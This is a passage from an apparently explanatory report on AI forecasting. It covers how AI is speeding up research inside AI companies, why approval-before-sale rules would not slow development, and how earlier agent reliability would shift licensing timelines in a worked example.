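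The use of AI inside AI companies already seems to be growing quickly. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, and seven months later about four times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. Employees probably overestimate such gains, and the group allows for this. The limits the group discusses are technical, such as computing power, training data and the time needed to train each new model. One of its forecasters thinks progress may come to depend on whether the agents' work is reliable enough for engineers to trust, and the company judges that for itself.

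Governments could still intervene, but requiring approval before sale would not be enough to slow research. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a panel's forecasts of when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would keep the model from customers while its developer went on using it. An effective rule would have to cover development itself. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments take this approach and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

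Automated research would affect licensed work indirectly, by making agents reliable sooner. If agents became reliable two years earlier in the worked example, the licensed median would move from autumn 2032 to autumn 2030. The wait for approval would still be more than three years, a larger part of the total.
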